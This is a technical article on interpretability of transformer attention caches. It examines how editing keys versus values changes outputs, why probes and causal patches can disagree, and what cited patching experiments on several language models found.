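If keys and queries have 64 coordinates with variance 1, both are about 8 units long. A key edit of length 4 that points exactly along the query would then change the score by about 4. An edit of the same length in a random direction would typically change it by about 0.5.

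### Key edits that do nothing

The last row of the table follows from a property of the softmax. Adding the same number $c$ to every score multiplies every exponential by $e^c$, and the factor cancels when the softmax divides by the sum. If the experimenter adds one vector $b$ to all the keys that a query $q$ is compared with, every score changes by the same amount, $q\cdot b/\sqrt d$, so the output does not change for any query or any length of $b$. Adding $b$ to all the values instead shifts the output by exactly $b$, because the weights sum to one.

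The cancellation happens only when $b$ is added to every key. Adding $b$ only to the keys of one sentence raises or lowers attention to that sentence as a whole, relative to the rest of the prompt. In models with rotary position encoding, the cancellation also requires adding $b$ after the rotation, because otherwise the scores would not all shift by the same amount.

Small key edits can also fail because the softmax is saturated, meaning one token has nearly all the weight. If "needle" has a weight of 0.999, lowering its score by 1 reduces the weight only to 0.997, but lowering it by 10 reduces it to 0.043. A token with a weight of 0.001 needs a score increase of 6.9 to reach a weight of one half. For that increase, the small-edit formula gives about one seventieth of the true change in weight.

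*Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) treats this flatness as a problem for training, since the gradients with respect to the scores vanish when one score dominates. It is equally a problem for interpreting a trained model. Attribution patching is a fast substitute for patching. It estimates the effect of replacing a vector as the change in the vector multiplied by the gradient of the model's output. Kramár and colleagues compared these estimates with real patches in the language model Pythia-12B and found that the estimates badly understated the importance of many components, especially keys and queries. Their correction, which recomputes the softmax exactly for each patched key or query and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model, accounted for most of the improvement they obtained there. So a tiny gradient at a key doesn't show that replacing the key would leave the model's output unchanged.

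A key edit can also have no effect when the tokens that exchange weight have the same value. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) call this "attention self-repair" in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. In their example, three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. Removing the score of either of the first two tokens moves its weight to the other, so the output stays at 1. Removing both scores moves all the weight to the third token, and the output falls to 0. An experimenter who tests one key at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

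The values don't even have to be equal. Let $m$ be the gap between the logits for "needle" and "comb", and let $g_i$ be the rate at which $m$ changes with the weight on token $i$. Edin and colleagues show that

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial s_j} = a_j\sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(g_j-g_i).$$

The effect of editing one key is close to zero whenever the values of all the tokens with substantial weight affect the answer equally, even if those values differ in other ways. Edin and colleagues report self-repair in all the inputs and language models they tested. Editing several keys together avoids the problem, and their method approximates this by computing the gradient through a flatter softmax.

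### A limit on the damage

Software that compresses the cache changes every key and value a little, which raises the question of how far the output can move in the worst case. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FAD-KV*, derive a bound for this. Let $E_k$ be the length of the largest error in any key, $E_v$ the same for values, $Q$ an upper limit on the length of the query and $\hat V$ an upper limit on the length of any compressed value. Then

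$$\lVert \hat o - o\rVert \;\le\; \frac{2\hat V Q E_k}{\sqrt d} + E_v,$$

where $\hat o$ is the output with the compressed cache. The proof follows the order of the computation. No score can change by more than $QE_k/\sqrt d$. The changes in the weights, added up without their signs, come to at most twice that, and each weight multiplies a value no longer than $\hat V$. The value errors enter only as a weighted average, so they contribute at most $E_v$.

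With $d=64$ and queries and values of length 8, the right-hand side is $16E_k + E_v$, so in the worst case the output is sixteen times as sensitive to key errors as to value errors. The output error comes near this bound only if the key errors lie along the query and push the scores of tokens with very different values in opposite directions. An identical error in every key would leave the output unchanged, but the bound still counts it in full. For large edits, the bound is also larger than any possible change in the output. In the two-token example, where $\hat V=1$, a score change of 4 gives a limit of 8, but the output always stays between $-1$ and $+1$ and so can change by at most 2. How much error real models tolerate in each half of the cache therefore has to be measured.

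### Editing both at once

Patching a complete cache entry replaces the key and the value together. If the weights go from $a_i$ to $a'_i$ and each value from $v_i$ to $v_i+\varepsilon_i$, the change in the output splits into three sums:

$$o'-o = \underbrace{\sum_i (a'_i-a_i)\,v_i}_{\text{keys alone}} + \underbrace{\sum_i a_i\,\varepsilon_i}_{\text{values alone}} + \underbrace{\sum_i (a'_i-a_i)\,\varepsilon_i}_{\text{interaction}}.$$

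The two edits interact because the key edit changes how much attention goes to the token whose value is edited, and that attention scales the value edit's effect on the output. In the two-token example, the key edit alone changes the output by $-1.523$ and the value edit alone by $+0.238$. These sum to $-1.285$, but making both edits together changes the output by $+0.238$. The interaction is the difference, $+1.523$, which completely cancels the effect of the key edit.

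Huang and colleagues tested whether this term matters in trained models. They ran two sizes of Qwen2.5 on two tasks: looking up the label of an entity in the prompt, and judging the sentiment of a film review from labelled examples. Each prompt had a partner of the same length with the labels reversed. They copied the keys, the values or both from the partner for one stretch of text in one layer, and measured how the gap between the logits for the two possible answers changed. They did 5,120 runs, including some with edits at partial strength.

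To predict the effect of the joint edits, they then calculated the change in the attention output exactly, with and without the interaction, and multiplied it by the gradient of the logit gap. The table gives the average prediction error in logits.

| Model | Task | Layer | Keys and values added separately | With the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Label lookup | 18 | 0.00104 | 0.000004 |
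| 0.5B | Sentiment | 18 | 0.00310 | 0.00003 |
| 1.5B | Label lookup | 14 | 0.00334 | 0.00008 |
| 1.5B | Label lookup | 21 | 0.108 | 0.008 |
| 1.5B | Sentiment | 14 | 0.00319 | 0.00034 |
| 1.5B | Sentiment | 21 | 0.110 | 0.005 |

In both layer-21 settings, adding the separate effects of the key swap and the value swap gave worse predictions than assuming that swapping the whole entry would do nothing. The same happens in the two-token example. Adding the two measured effects therefore doesn't show what swapping the whole entry would do.

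The interaction hardly matters for weak edits. The separate effects shrink roughly in proportion to the strength of the edit, while the interaction shrinks roughly with its square, so at a tenth of the strength the interaction falls to about a hundredth. But full patches are strong edits. For label lookup in layer 21, a version that kept only the leading, quadratic part of the interaction was nearly as good as the exact one at a tenth of full strength (an average error of 0.00024 compared with 0.00017) and eleven times worse at full strength.

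The three-part formula follows from algebra and holds in any standard attention head. The experiment also showed that, in these settings, the rest of the model responded almost linearly to the change, so a local calculation could predict the answer. This experimental evidence comes from one family of small models, and the 0.5B model was close to guessing on label lookup, with 46.9% accuracy on a two-way choice.

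### Later queries

These formulas apply to each later query separately. For the query at position $t$, with weight $a_{tj}$ on the edited token and output $o_t$, the two edits give

$$\delta o_t = a_{tj}\,\delta v_j \qquad\text{and}\qquad \delta o_t \approx a_{tj}\,(v_j-o_t)\,\frac{q_t\cdot\delta k_j}{\sqrt d}.$$

A value edit moves the output in the same direction for every query that attends to the token, by an amount that depends on how much attention the query gives it. A key edit can have opposite effects on different queries. If it makes the key at "needle" match queries about Box B instead of Box F, a query about Box B will attend more to that token, and a query about Box F will shift its attention to other tokens. Kramár and colleagues therefore estimate the importance of a key by adding up its effects on all the queries that read it.

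While a model is still writing its answer, some of these queries don't exist yet, so an experimenter can measure an edit's effect on the next token but not its effect fifty tokens later. Hwang, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression*, choose which cache entries to delete by the predicted effect on the next token, and they note that later queries may amplify or dampen the disturbance.

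### Direct and total effects

The change in a head's output still has to get through the rest of the model. Suppose the edited head writes at the colon, where the model will predict the next word. The head adds $(o'-o)W_O$ to the residual stream. Part of the effect on the answer comes from this addition travelling straight to the final layer while every later attention and feed-forward layer adds what it added before. This is the *direct effect*. Ignoring the final normalisation, the gap between the logits for "needle" and "comb" changes by

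$$(o'-o)\,W_O\cdot(u_{\text{needle}}-u_{\text{comb}}),$$

where $u$ is the vector with which the model's output layer scores each word. The later layers also read the altered stream and add something different from before, which produces the *indirect effect*. The *total effect* is the sum of the two, and it is what the experimenter observes when she makes the edit and runs the whole model. A head that writes at an earlier position has no direct effect on the next word, because only attention in a later layer can bring the change to the colon.

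The direct effect often predicts the total effect fairly well. Hwang and colleagues estimated the direct effect of deleting sets of cache entries in LLaMA3.1-8B, and their estimates had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the results of full runs in which those entries were masked. The correlation was 0.45 when the deletions were ranked by the attention the entries had received, and 0.53 when they were ranked by the size of the change in the attention outputs. The distance the outputs move is therefore much less useful to know than whether they move in a direction that affects the next word.

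But later layers can also undo most of a change. Normalisation does some of this. Edin and colleagues explain that when an ablation shortens the residual stream, the model divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything left in the stream. Kramár and colleagues measured the ratio of direct to total effect for neurons in the feed-forward layers. The median ratio was 0.77 among neurons that have a direct effect, but it was 12.2 for one neuron that attribution patching had missed, so that neuron's total effect was only about 8% as large as its direct effect. The same can happen to an edited key or value. If the logits don't change, either the edit didn't change the head's output $o$, or it did and a later layer may have compensated. Recording $o$ before and after the edit distinguishes the two cases.

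## How can a probe succeed on one half of the cache while the other half controls the output?

In each layer, the model computes a token's key and value from the same vector, the residual stream at that token. A fact in that vector can therefore reach both halves of the cache entry, and a probe may find it in either. But the model uses the fact in the key only if later queries point along the direction that encodes it, and uses the fact in the value only if later layers respond to that direction after attention has weighted the value.

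### One residual vector, two projections

Let $\bar h$ be the residual stream that enters a layer at position $p$, after normalisation. The layer then stores

$$k = R_p(\bar hW_K),\qquad v = \bar hW_V,$$

where $R_p$ is the rotation for that position. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, use these formulas to prove that software can throw the cache away and recompute it without error. The proof is short. Filling the cache and recomputing it later apply the same normalisation, the same fixed matrices and, for the key, the same rotation. If the operations run in the same order, the results agree to the last bit.

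Qasim and colleagues checked this in six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. In every layer with full attention, the largest difference between cached and recomputed vectors was exactly zero. The mismatches were in Gemma 3-4B, where 29 of 34 layers let a token attend only to a recent window of text. In those layers the recomputed values matched but the keys did not, which Qasim and colleagues attribute to a rotation that counts positions from the start of the window. Each model also generated the same 30 tokens with and without a cache.

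The paper goes further and claims that one stored residual vector per token is enough for all layers. The proof doesn't cover that, because its formulas use the residual stream entering each layer. To get a key in layer 20 from the residual stream in layer 5, the software would have to run the layers in between, which also attend to other tokens. The narrower result already had practical uses in earlier systems such as HCache, which *XQuant* (2025) describes as saving the input to the attention layers and recomputing keys and values from it.

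So any information the cache contains about the prompt is also in the residual stream. But the keys and the values may each contain only part of the information in the residual stream, and the model may use only part of what they contain.

### Readable traces and used traces

Suppose that $\bar h = zu + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, $u$ is the direction that encodes it, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else in the vector. Leaving the rotation aside, both halves of the entry contain a trace of $z$:

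$$k = z\,uW_K + \varepsilon W_K,\qquad v = z\,uW_V + \varepsilon W_V.$$

A probe on the keys has to distinguish the trace $t = uW_K$ from the variation that $\varepsilon W_K$ causes. If $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian with covariance matrix $C$, the best linear probe is right with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{t\,\Sigma^{-1}t^\top}\right),\qquad \Sigma = W_K^\top C\,W_K.$$

The same formula holds for the values, with $W_V$ in place of $W_K$.

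Reversing the sign of $z$ in only the key changes the token's score by $-2z\,q\cdot(uW_K)/\sqrt d$. Reversing it in only the value changes the head's output by $-2z\,a\,uW_V$, where $a$ is the token's attention weight, and $W_O$ then maps this change into the residual stream. These effects depend on $q$, $a$ and $W_O$, none of which appears in the probe's formula. A feature that a probe can read equally well from both halves can therefore influence the output through one, both or neither.

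Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured how features found by sparse autoencoders draw attention through their keys in two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. They predicted the attention score between any feature at a querying token and any feature at a stored token by multiplying each feature's direction by the query and key matrices of every head in the next layer. They called a feature a "key hub" if, in at least one head, the ten features that attend to it most would give it over a quarter of their attention on average.

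To test the prediction, Liu and Deng removed a hub feature from the residual stream and recorded how the attention weights changed. They compared this with the effect of removing a non-hub feature of similar strength that was active at the same position. Removing the hub changed the attention from later tokens more in 88% to 98% of pairs, and the median ratio between the two effects ranged from 9 to 37 across their tests. So the overlap between $uW_K$ and possible queries, which can be calculated from the weights, is a good guide to which features affect routing. Liu and Deng didn't measure the model's answers in this test, so it doesn't show how much the routing affected those answers.

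They also compared these features with ones that push the output towards a coherent group of words. In the Gemma models, the word-related features had lower attention scores on average in most layers, although the two groups overlapped a lot. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, features that recognise input words could have higher scores. The features that steer attention are therefore only partly distinct from those that contribute words.

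The model may need a direction even if it overlaps little with the queries. Qasim and colleagues wrote the score as $\bar h_iW_QW_K^\top\bar h_j^\top/\sqrt d$ and measured how the strength of the matrix $W_QW_K^\top$ is spread over directions. On average, about a third of the available directions accounted for 90% of its squared strength. Halving the rank of the projections in two small models kept over 95% of the squared strength, but only 5% to 15% of the generated tokens still matched the original output.

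Engineers who compress the cache must also choose which directions to keep. *KQ-SVD* (2025) contrasts methods that choose them from the keys alone with one that uses keys and queries together. A method that uses only the keys will keep a direction along which the keys vary widely, even if no query has a component along it.

### Two constructed cases

The next cases are thought experiments, not findings about trained models. A query at the final colon reads two stored tokens through one head. Let $z$ be $+1$ if the right answer is "needle" and $-1$ if it is "comb", and let the model answer "needle" whenever the head's output is positive. The query already includes the factor $1/\sqrt d$, and the second token's key is zero, so its score is always 0.

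In the first case, *the values control the answer and a probe can read $z$ from the keys*. The first token's key is $(2, z)$ and the query is $(1, 0)$, so the score is 2 for either $z$ and the attention weights are 0.881 and 0.119. The first token's value is $z$ and the second's is 0, so the output is $0.881z$. A probe can read $z$ perfectly from the key's second coordinate. Patching in the value from a prompt with the opposite $z$ reverses the answer, but patching in the key changes nothing because the query's second coordinate is 0.

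In the second case, the keys control the output, but a probe can read $z$ from the values. The first token's key is $(2z, 0)$, so its score is $2z$. The values are $(1, z)$ and $(-1, 0)$, and $W_O$ passes on only their first coordinate. For $z=1$, the output is $0.881-0.119 = 0.762$. For $z=-1$, the attention weights swap and the output is $-0.762$, so patching the key reverses the output. A probe reads $z$ perfectly from the second coordinate of the first token's value, but patching that value has no effect because $W_O$ discards that coordinate.

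In both models, a linear probe can also read $z$ from the half of the cache that controls the answer. Probes would score 100% on both keys and values in each model, so an experimenter who ran only probes could not tell the models apart.

### Hiding the controlling half from the probe

A small change makes the separation complete. Let $r$ be a random sign that is fixed within a prompt, independent of $z$, and known at both the first token and the colon. It might depend on a word at the start of the prompt, to which both positions have attended. An earlier feed-forward layer computes the product $zr$ and adds it to the residual stream, next to $z$. The key matrix takes only the product, so the first token's key is $(2zr, 0)$. The query is $(r, 0)$. Since $r^2 = 1$, the score is

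$$2zr\cdot r = 2z,$$

exactly as in the second case, and with the same values the output is again $\pm0.762$. But for either value of $z$, the key is $(2,0)$ in half the prompts and $(-2,0)$ in the other half. A linear probe on the keys does no better than chance, although the keys determine every answer.

The values can hide $z$ in a similar way. Suppose the first token has the key $(2, z)$ and the query is $(1, 0)$, as in the first case, but the token's value is $zr$. The head then outputs $0.881zr$, and a later feed-forward layer multiplies this by the $r$ in the residual stream at the colon to get $0.881z$. Four units are enough for this multiplication, as in the earlier example with a product of two signs.

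The table compares the four cases. The probes read the first token's key or value. Each edit replaces that vector with the one from a prompt with the same $r$ but the opposite $z$. The outputs are for $z=+1$. For the sign-coded value, the output is the number after the later layer multiplies it by $r$.

| Constructed case | Linear probe on keys | Linear probe on values | Output after key edit | Output after value edit |
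|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values control, $z$ readable in both | 100% | 100% | 0.881 (no change) | 0.881 → −0.881 |
| Keys control, $z$ readable in both | 100% | 100% | 0.762 → −0.762 | 0.762 (no change) |
| Sign-coded key controls | 50% | 100% | 0.762 → −0.762 | 0.762 (no change) |
| Sign-coded value controls | 100% | 50% | 0.881 (no change) | 0.881 → −0.881 |

In the last two rows, the probe succeeds only on the half that has no effect.

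The edits in these rows work because the two prompts have the same $r$. An experimenter who doesn't know about the sign would probably choose source prompts without matching $r$. With the sign-coded key, patching from prompts with the opposite $z$ would then reverse the answer half the time. So would patching from prompts with the same $z$, because a key with the same $z$ and the opposite $r$ has the opposite sign. She would find that the key matters, but comparing the two groups would suggest that the key has nothing to do with $z$.

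### What the cases require

The first case works only if none of the queries that read the key use its second coordinate. This is a strong condition in models with grouped-query attention, because several query heads share each key and the edit has an effect if even one of them uses that coordinate. The second case requires that $W_O$ drops the value's extra coordinate, or that no later layer uses what that coordinate adds to the residual stream.

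In the sign-coded cases, the probe's accuracy also depends on the prompts used to train it. If $r$ is always $+1$ in those prompts, a linear probe reads $z$ perfectly from the sign-coded key but gets every answer wrong on prompts where $r$ is $-1$. If $r$ is $+1$ in 80% of the prompts, the probe reaches 80% accuracy. The probe therefore scores at chance only if both signs are equally common in the prompts.

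A non-linear probe does no better on the sign-coded key, because $zr$ on its own is statistically independent of $z$. It would succeed if the key also stored $r$ in another coordinate, since it could multiply the two. The query supplies $r$, but a linear probe on the concatenated query and key still fails, because $z$ is the product of two signs. The probe would have to multiply the query by the key, as the attention head does. It is simpler to probe the attention weights, since the weight on the first token is 0.881 for one answer and 0.119 for the other.

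The code hidden in the values also needs an extra layer that the code hidden in the keys does not. A score is a product of query and key, so attention can undo the sign on a key. Values enter the head's output only through a weighted sum and a fixed matrix, so a later non-linear layer has to undo the sign on a value.

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) contains a theorem that if a model reads a feature through a fixed linear map, the relevant information must lie in the same subspace in every context. The output layer and the path from values to the residual stream are both fixed linear maps. So if a head's output goes straight to the output layer and determines the answer there, a linear probe on that output should find the answer. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for a key, because the model compares each key with queries that point in different directions.

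Saurez and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with a non-linear one. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%. Guessing among 97 answers would give about 1%, so the probe did recover some information. In runs where the model arranged its numbers in a circle, linear probes also succeeded. A model whose hidden states are read non-linearly can therefore store information in a form that linear probes miss, but it doesn't have to.

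### Rotation as a built-in code

Rotary position encoding rotates each pair of coordinates in every key by an angle $\varphi$ that depends on the token's position. Suppose a key stores $z$ in one pair as $(z, 0)$. After rotation, the cache holds $(z\cos\varphi, z\sin\varphi)$. If the tokens in the experiment appear at positions that spread $\varphi$ evenly around the circle, this pair has the same distribution for $z=+1$ and $z=-1$, so no probe can read $z$ from it without knowing the position. The query rotates too, so for a given query, the pair's contribution to the attention score depends only on $z$ and the distance between the tokens.

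The rotation is much easier to correct for than a hidden sign, because the experimenter knows every token's position. In *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026) undid the rotation exactly before fitting linear maps from one model's keys to another's, which generally improved the fit. Real keys also have pairs of coordinates that rotate so slowly that a probe might read them even without the correction. Still, a probe's failure on rotated keys from many positions is weak evidence that the keys lack the information.

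### How far apart can the two halves be?

The constructed heads have keys with only two coordinates, so they can leave out most of the residual stream. In a whole layer of a real model, the keys may leave out nothing. In many models that give every head its own keys, the key matrix for all heads together is square and invertible. Graef and Wasielewski use this in *Slim attention* (2025) to store only the keys and compute the values from them:

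$$V = K\,W_K^{-1}W_V,$$

where $K$ and $V$ contain the unrotated keys and the values of all heads. A linear probe with weights $w$ on the values therefore has an exact equivalent on the keys, with weights $W_K^{-1}W_Vw$. The accuracy formula gives the same result. When $W_K$ is invertible, it cancels, and

$$t\,\Sigma^{-1}t^\top = u\,C^{-1}u^\top,$$

which is the expression for a probe on the residual stream itself. Karbevski and Mijoski, in *WK, WV is (Linearly) All You Need*, show that one can even set the key matrix to the identity without loss of expressivity, if an earlier part of the model takes over its work. The keys are then simply the residual stream.

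In such a layer, any fact that is linearly readable from the values is also linearly readable from the keys of all heads together, though it may not be readable from a single head's key. A trained probe may still miss the fact if $W_K$ shrinks the direction $u$ a lot. Reading $u$ then takes very large probe weights, which training may not find if data is limited or large weights are penalized.

Grouped-query attention often removes this guarantee, because it makes the key matrix narrower than the residual stream. According to Qasim and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B has a residual stream of 1,536 coordinates and two key heads of 128 coordinates each. Its keys have 256 coordinates per layer, so the key matrix discards at least 1,280 directions, as does the value matrix. In principle, the keys and values could keep entirely different directions.

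In trained models, the information in keys and values does overlap. In *Cache Me If You Must*, Shutova, Malinovskii and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict keys from values and values from keys in Llama-3.2-3B, and tested them on held-out text. They found strong dependence within each layer. They attribute it to the shared input, and attribute the part the probes couldn't predict to the reduced width under grouped-query attention. They measured the share of the vectors' total variance that a probe explains, so a fact that accounts for only 1% of that variance could fall entirely within the part the probe misses.

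Delgado, Hazard and colleagues (*LowRAM*, 2026) report that a small non-linear network can predict most of a head's values from its keys. They fit the network to the same text whose values it reconstructs, and store corrections for the tokens it predicts worst. This saves memory, but it is weaker evidence than a held-out probe would give of how well keys predict values in general. They also found that lower reconstruction error only weakly predicted better task performance.

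Heo and colleagues found the same when they gave a model a cache translated from a related model. Across 12 evaluations, the accuracy that the receiving model retained on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts, had a correlation of −0.20 with the share of variance that the translation explained and 0.57 with the similarity of the attention outputs. With so few evaluations neither number is precise, but the difference fits their explanation that errors do the most damage in directions that attention is sensitive to.

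Even if both halves stored the same information, the model could use them differently. *Keyless Attention* (2026) removes the keys and compares queries with values through an additional matrix. The paper reports that this matches standard attention in language modelling with half the cache. Each token has only one stored vector, so a probe for routing and a probe for payload would read the same numbers. The attention scores could still depend on one direction in that vector while $W_O$ passes on another.

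## What happens when keys and values are swapped separately?

In the constructed heads, we chose whether the key or the value would control the answer. In a trained model, an experimenter can find out which one does by copying only the keys or only the values from one run into another. Several groups did this in 2026, and their results seem to conflict. Sometimes copying the values transfers the answer and copying the keys has no effect, and sometimes the reverse happens. How the two prompts in each experiment differ explains much of the conflict, because copying can only transfer what differs between the two runs.

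### Where to read, and what is stored there

Suppose the target prompt is "Box F has the needle. Box B has the comb. Box F contains:" and a single head at the colon looks up the answer. Suppose also that the head's key at each item contains only the box's letter, and its value contains only the item. The table shows the answer after patching the keys, the values or both at the two items, for each of three source prompts.

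| Source prompt | Keys patched | Values patched | Both patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box F has the pencil. Box B has the comb. | needle | pencil | pencil |
| Box B has the needle. Box F has the comb. | comb | needle | comb |
| Box B has the pencil. Box F has the spoon. | comb | pencil | spoon |

If the source prompt only puts a different item in Box F, the value patch alone produces the whole change in the answer. If it swaps the letters and leaves the items in place, the key patch alone produces the change, because the query about Box F now matches the key at "comb". When the source prompt differs in both respects, each of the three patches gives a different answer, which shows what that patch moved.

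The formula for editing keys and values together gives the same predictions. Its keys-only term is zero if the target's query gives the source's keys the same attention weights as the target's own keys, and its values-only term is zero if the two runs have the same values wherever the query attends.

A key patch can have no effect even when the model needs the keys, because the keys from both runs may work equally well for this query. The same caution applies to value patches.

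### Finding a letter in an image

The clearest test of these predictions used Qwen3-VL-8B, a model for images and text. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed it a strip of four panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" The source and target runs had different images and questions, chosen so that each kind of information a patch could move would lead to a different letter, as in the last row of the table above.

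They tested each of the 1,152 attention heads separately on 200 pairs, used another 100 pairs to decide how many heads to patch together, and tested the combined patch on 500 new pairs. Three groups of heads mattered. At the word "star", *binding heads* find the panel with the star. At the colon after "Answer", *relay heads* retrieve that panel's location from the earlier text. Also at the colon, *gaze heads* use the location to attend to the panel and read its letter.

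| Heads | Patched from the source run | Answer after the patch | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | Queries | Target's letter in the shape that the source asked for | 81.0% |
| Binding | Image keys | Target's letter in the panel where the source image has the target's shape | 83.1% |
| Binding | Queries and image keys | Target's letter in the panel that the source run looked up | 95.0% |
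| Binding | Image values | Unchanged | 95.4% |
| Relay | Values | Target's letter in the panel that the source run looked up | 87.5% |
| Gaze | Queries | Target's letter in the panel that the source run looked up | 74.0% |
| Gaze | Image values | Source's letter in the target's panel | 93.7% |

Patching the same number of randomly chosen heads produced the expected change in at most 0.1% of pairs for the binding and relay heads, and in at most about 2% for the gaze heads.

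The keys of the binding heads and the values of the gaze heads behave like the two halves of the imagined entry in the box prompt. When the binding heads' keys come from the source, the model attends to the star's position in the source image but still reads the letter from its own image. When the gaze heads' values come from the source, those heads attend to the correct panel but retrieve the wrong letter.

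Patching the binding heads' values left the answer unchanged. Gandikota and colleagues conclude that these values contain the location of each panel. Each panel has the same location in both images, so the patch replaced each value with one that was equivalent for this purpose. The model does use the location, since the relay heads carry it to the colon, but patching between these two images couldn't show this.

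The relay heads complicate the division between routing and payload. Patching their values left their queries and keys unchanged, so their attention weights stayed the same. But these heads carried a location to the colon, and the gaze heads then used that location in their queries. When Gandikota and colleagues patched the output of the binding heads and held the gaze heads' queries at their original values, the target kept its own answer in 98.4% of pairs. Editing the values in one layer can therefore change the answer entirely through routing in a later layer.

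The same heads also worked, without a new search, when the questions named colours or small drawings instead of shapes. Patching the binding heads' image keys had the expected effect in 99.8% of pairs for colours and 97.5% for drawings. The gaze heads were more specialised. When each panel contained a three-letter word and the model had to write the whole word, patching their image values produced the source's word in only 1.4% of pairs. The images are synthetic, and most of the detailed evidence comes from this one model, though the paper reports the same three groups of heads in versions with 2 to 32 billion parameters.

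### Arithmetic without written steps

Latent chain-of-thought models represent intermediate reasoning steps as internal vectors instead of text. Each step adds a position to the cache, with its own keys and values in every layer. In *SCIT*, Ding, Huang and Yang (2026) asked which part of the cache carries the intermediate results. Their main model, CODI-GPT2, is a 12-layer GPT-2 that takes six latent steps before it answers.

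In one of their examples, Alice has 7 red and 8 blue balls and gives away 2 red ones, so 13 are left. In the source problem, 11 red balls remain after the gift. If a patch carries this number into the target run, where there are 8 blue balls, the answer should change from 13 to 19. Ding and colleagues patched the latent positions and counted how often the expected answer became the most probable of a fixed set of candidates. The results for the ball problems were:

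| Patched | After step 5 | After step 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | 0% | 0% |
| Values | 75.0% | 100% |
| Keys and values | 58.3% | 100% |

After step 5, patching in the source's keys and values together worked less often than patching in its values alone, even though its keys had no effect by themselves. This is another case where the separate effects of keys and values don't predict their joint effect.

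The two problems in a pair have the same wording but different numbers. The quantity the target run needs is therefore probably at the same latent positions in both, as with the pencil in Box F, and we should expect the values to carry it. Ding and colleagues also set parts of the cache to zero. The model still preferred its original answer in 90.0% of cases with the latent keys zeroed, but in only 42.5% with the latent values zeroed. So this model seems to need little from the latent keys. Those positions still receive some attention when their keys are zero, which may be enough.

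The effect is concentrated in a few layers, latent positions and heads. At the last step of the ball problems, patching the values in layers 8 and 9 alone transferred the answer in about 90% of cases, compared with at most 2.9% for layers 10 and 11 and at most 0.8% for layers 0 to 7. Replacing only the last latent position worked in 20.3% of cases, while replacing the last three or more worked in at least 98.4%. No single head was sufficient, but the eight most effective heads together transferred the answer in 96.8% of cases, compared with 2.0% for eight random ones.

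Two controls make it more credible that the values carry the calculation. In the first, Ding and colleagues used source problems that only partly matched the required arithmetic. When the model wrote out its answer freely, these sources led to the expected number in 0.6% of cases, compared with 97.8% for fully matching sources. In the second, they replaced the late values with those from an unrelated problem, and the original answer remained the most probable in only 21.1% of cases.

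However, the result depends on the particular trained model. Ding and colleagues trained three more models of the same type with different random seeds. All three solved the problems, but patching the values in layers 8 and 9 transferred the answer in only 5% to 14% of cases. Patching the values in all layers transferred it in 21% to 48%. Patching the whole cache, both keys and values, transferred it in 87% to 91%, so the information was still in the cache but less localised.

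In models with 8 billion parameters, the latent positions no longer carried the answer. Ding and colleagues found that patching the keys, the values or both at those positions had no effect, while patching the cache of the written prompt transferred the answer in nearly every case. The prompt patch replaced keys and values together, so it can't show whether the keys or the values were responsible. *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) has the same limitation, because its experiments moved whole caches between fine-tuned and original models.

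In CODI-GPT2, probe results and causal effects also differ within the values alone. Swapping the values controlled the answer, but probes could read only the input quantities well from them, and the intermediate and final results only partly. When Ding and colleagues instead moved the values along a direction that a probe had found, the probe's output shifted strongly, but the intended answer didn't overtake the original one.

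### An edit that outlasts its own step

In both of these experiments, the source and target runs had different inputs. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (Huang and Liu, 2026) compared two runs on the same prompt, "Pick one integer in the inclusive interval [1, 30]." Qwen3-4B normally answers 17. Adding about 1.8 to the activation of one neuron in layer 29, just before the answer, made it choose 15 instead.

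Both answers begin with the digit 1, which the model generates as a separate token. Huang and Liu removed the edit before the model processed this digit, so the edit could affect the second digit only through the cache. Because the neuron comes after the attention step in layer 29, the only cached keys and values the edit could change were those in layers 30 to 35 at the position before the answer.

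After the digit 1, the log-probability of 7 was 0.390 higher than that of 5 in the unedited run, and 0.030 lower in the edited one. Exchanging all the affected keys and values between the runs reproduced this change exactly. Exchanging them in layers 32 and 33 alone produced about 68% of it. When Huang and Liu exchanged the keys and values separately in those layers, the values accounted for about 54% of the whole change and the keys for about 14%.

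These shares add up to the joint effect, within rounding. This fits the earlier result that key and value edits interact little when they are weak, since changing a single neuron is a much weaker edit than replacing one prompt's entries with another's.

The design gives us no reason to expect either the keys or the values to have the larger effect, because the prompt is identical in both runs and the neuron's contribution passes through both the key and the value matrices. Huang and Liu decided in advance to call the values dominant if they accounted for at least 80% of the joint effect, and the values fell just short of that in at least one direction of the exchange. They also note that swapping keys and values separately doesn't separate routing from content, because either swap in layer 32 can alter queries in later layers.

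Counting changed answers would have been misleading here. Copying the edited keys and values of layers 32 and 33 into the unedited run left the answer at 17, while copying the unedited ones into the edited run changed the answer from 15 back to 17. But the two exchanges moved the gap between 7 and 5 by almost the same amount, 0.285 and 0.287. Only the second changed the answer because the edited run started much closer to the point where the answer flips.

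The immediate contribution of an attention head that reads these values can also be a misleading guide to its final effect. With the patched values, head 26 in layer 33 and the other 31 heads of that layer made nearly the same direct contribution to the gap between 7 and 5 (0.022 and 0.023). The later layers amplified head 26's contribution much more, so that its final effect was 0.153 and that of the others 0.034. When Huang and Liu held the outputs of the last two feed-forward layers fixed, the difference between these effects fell from 0.119 to 0.0025.

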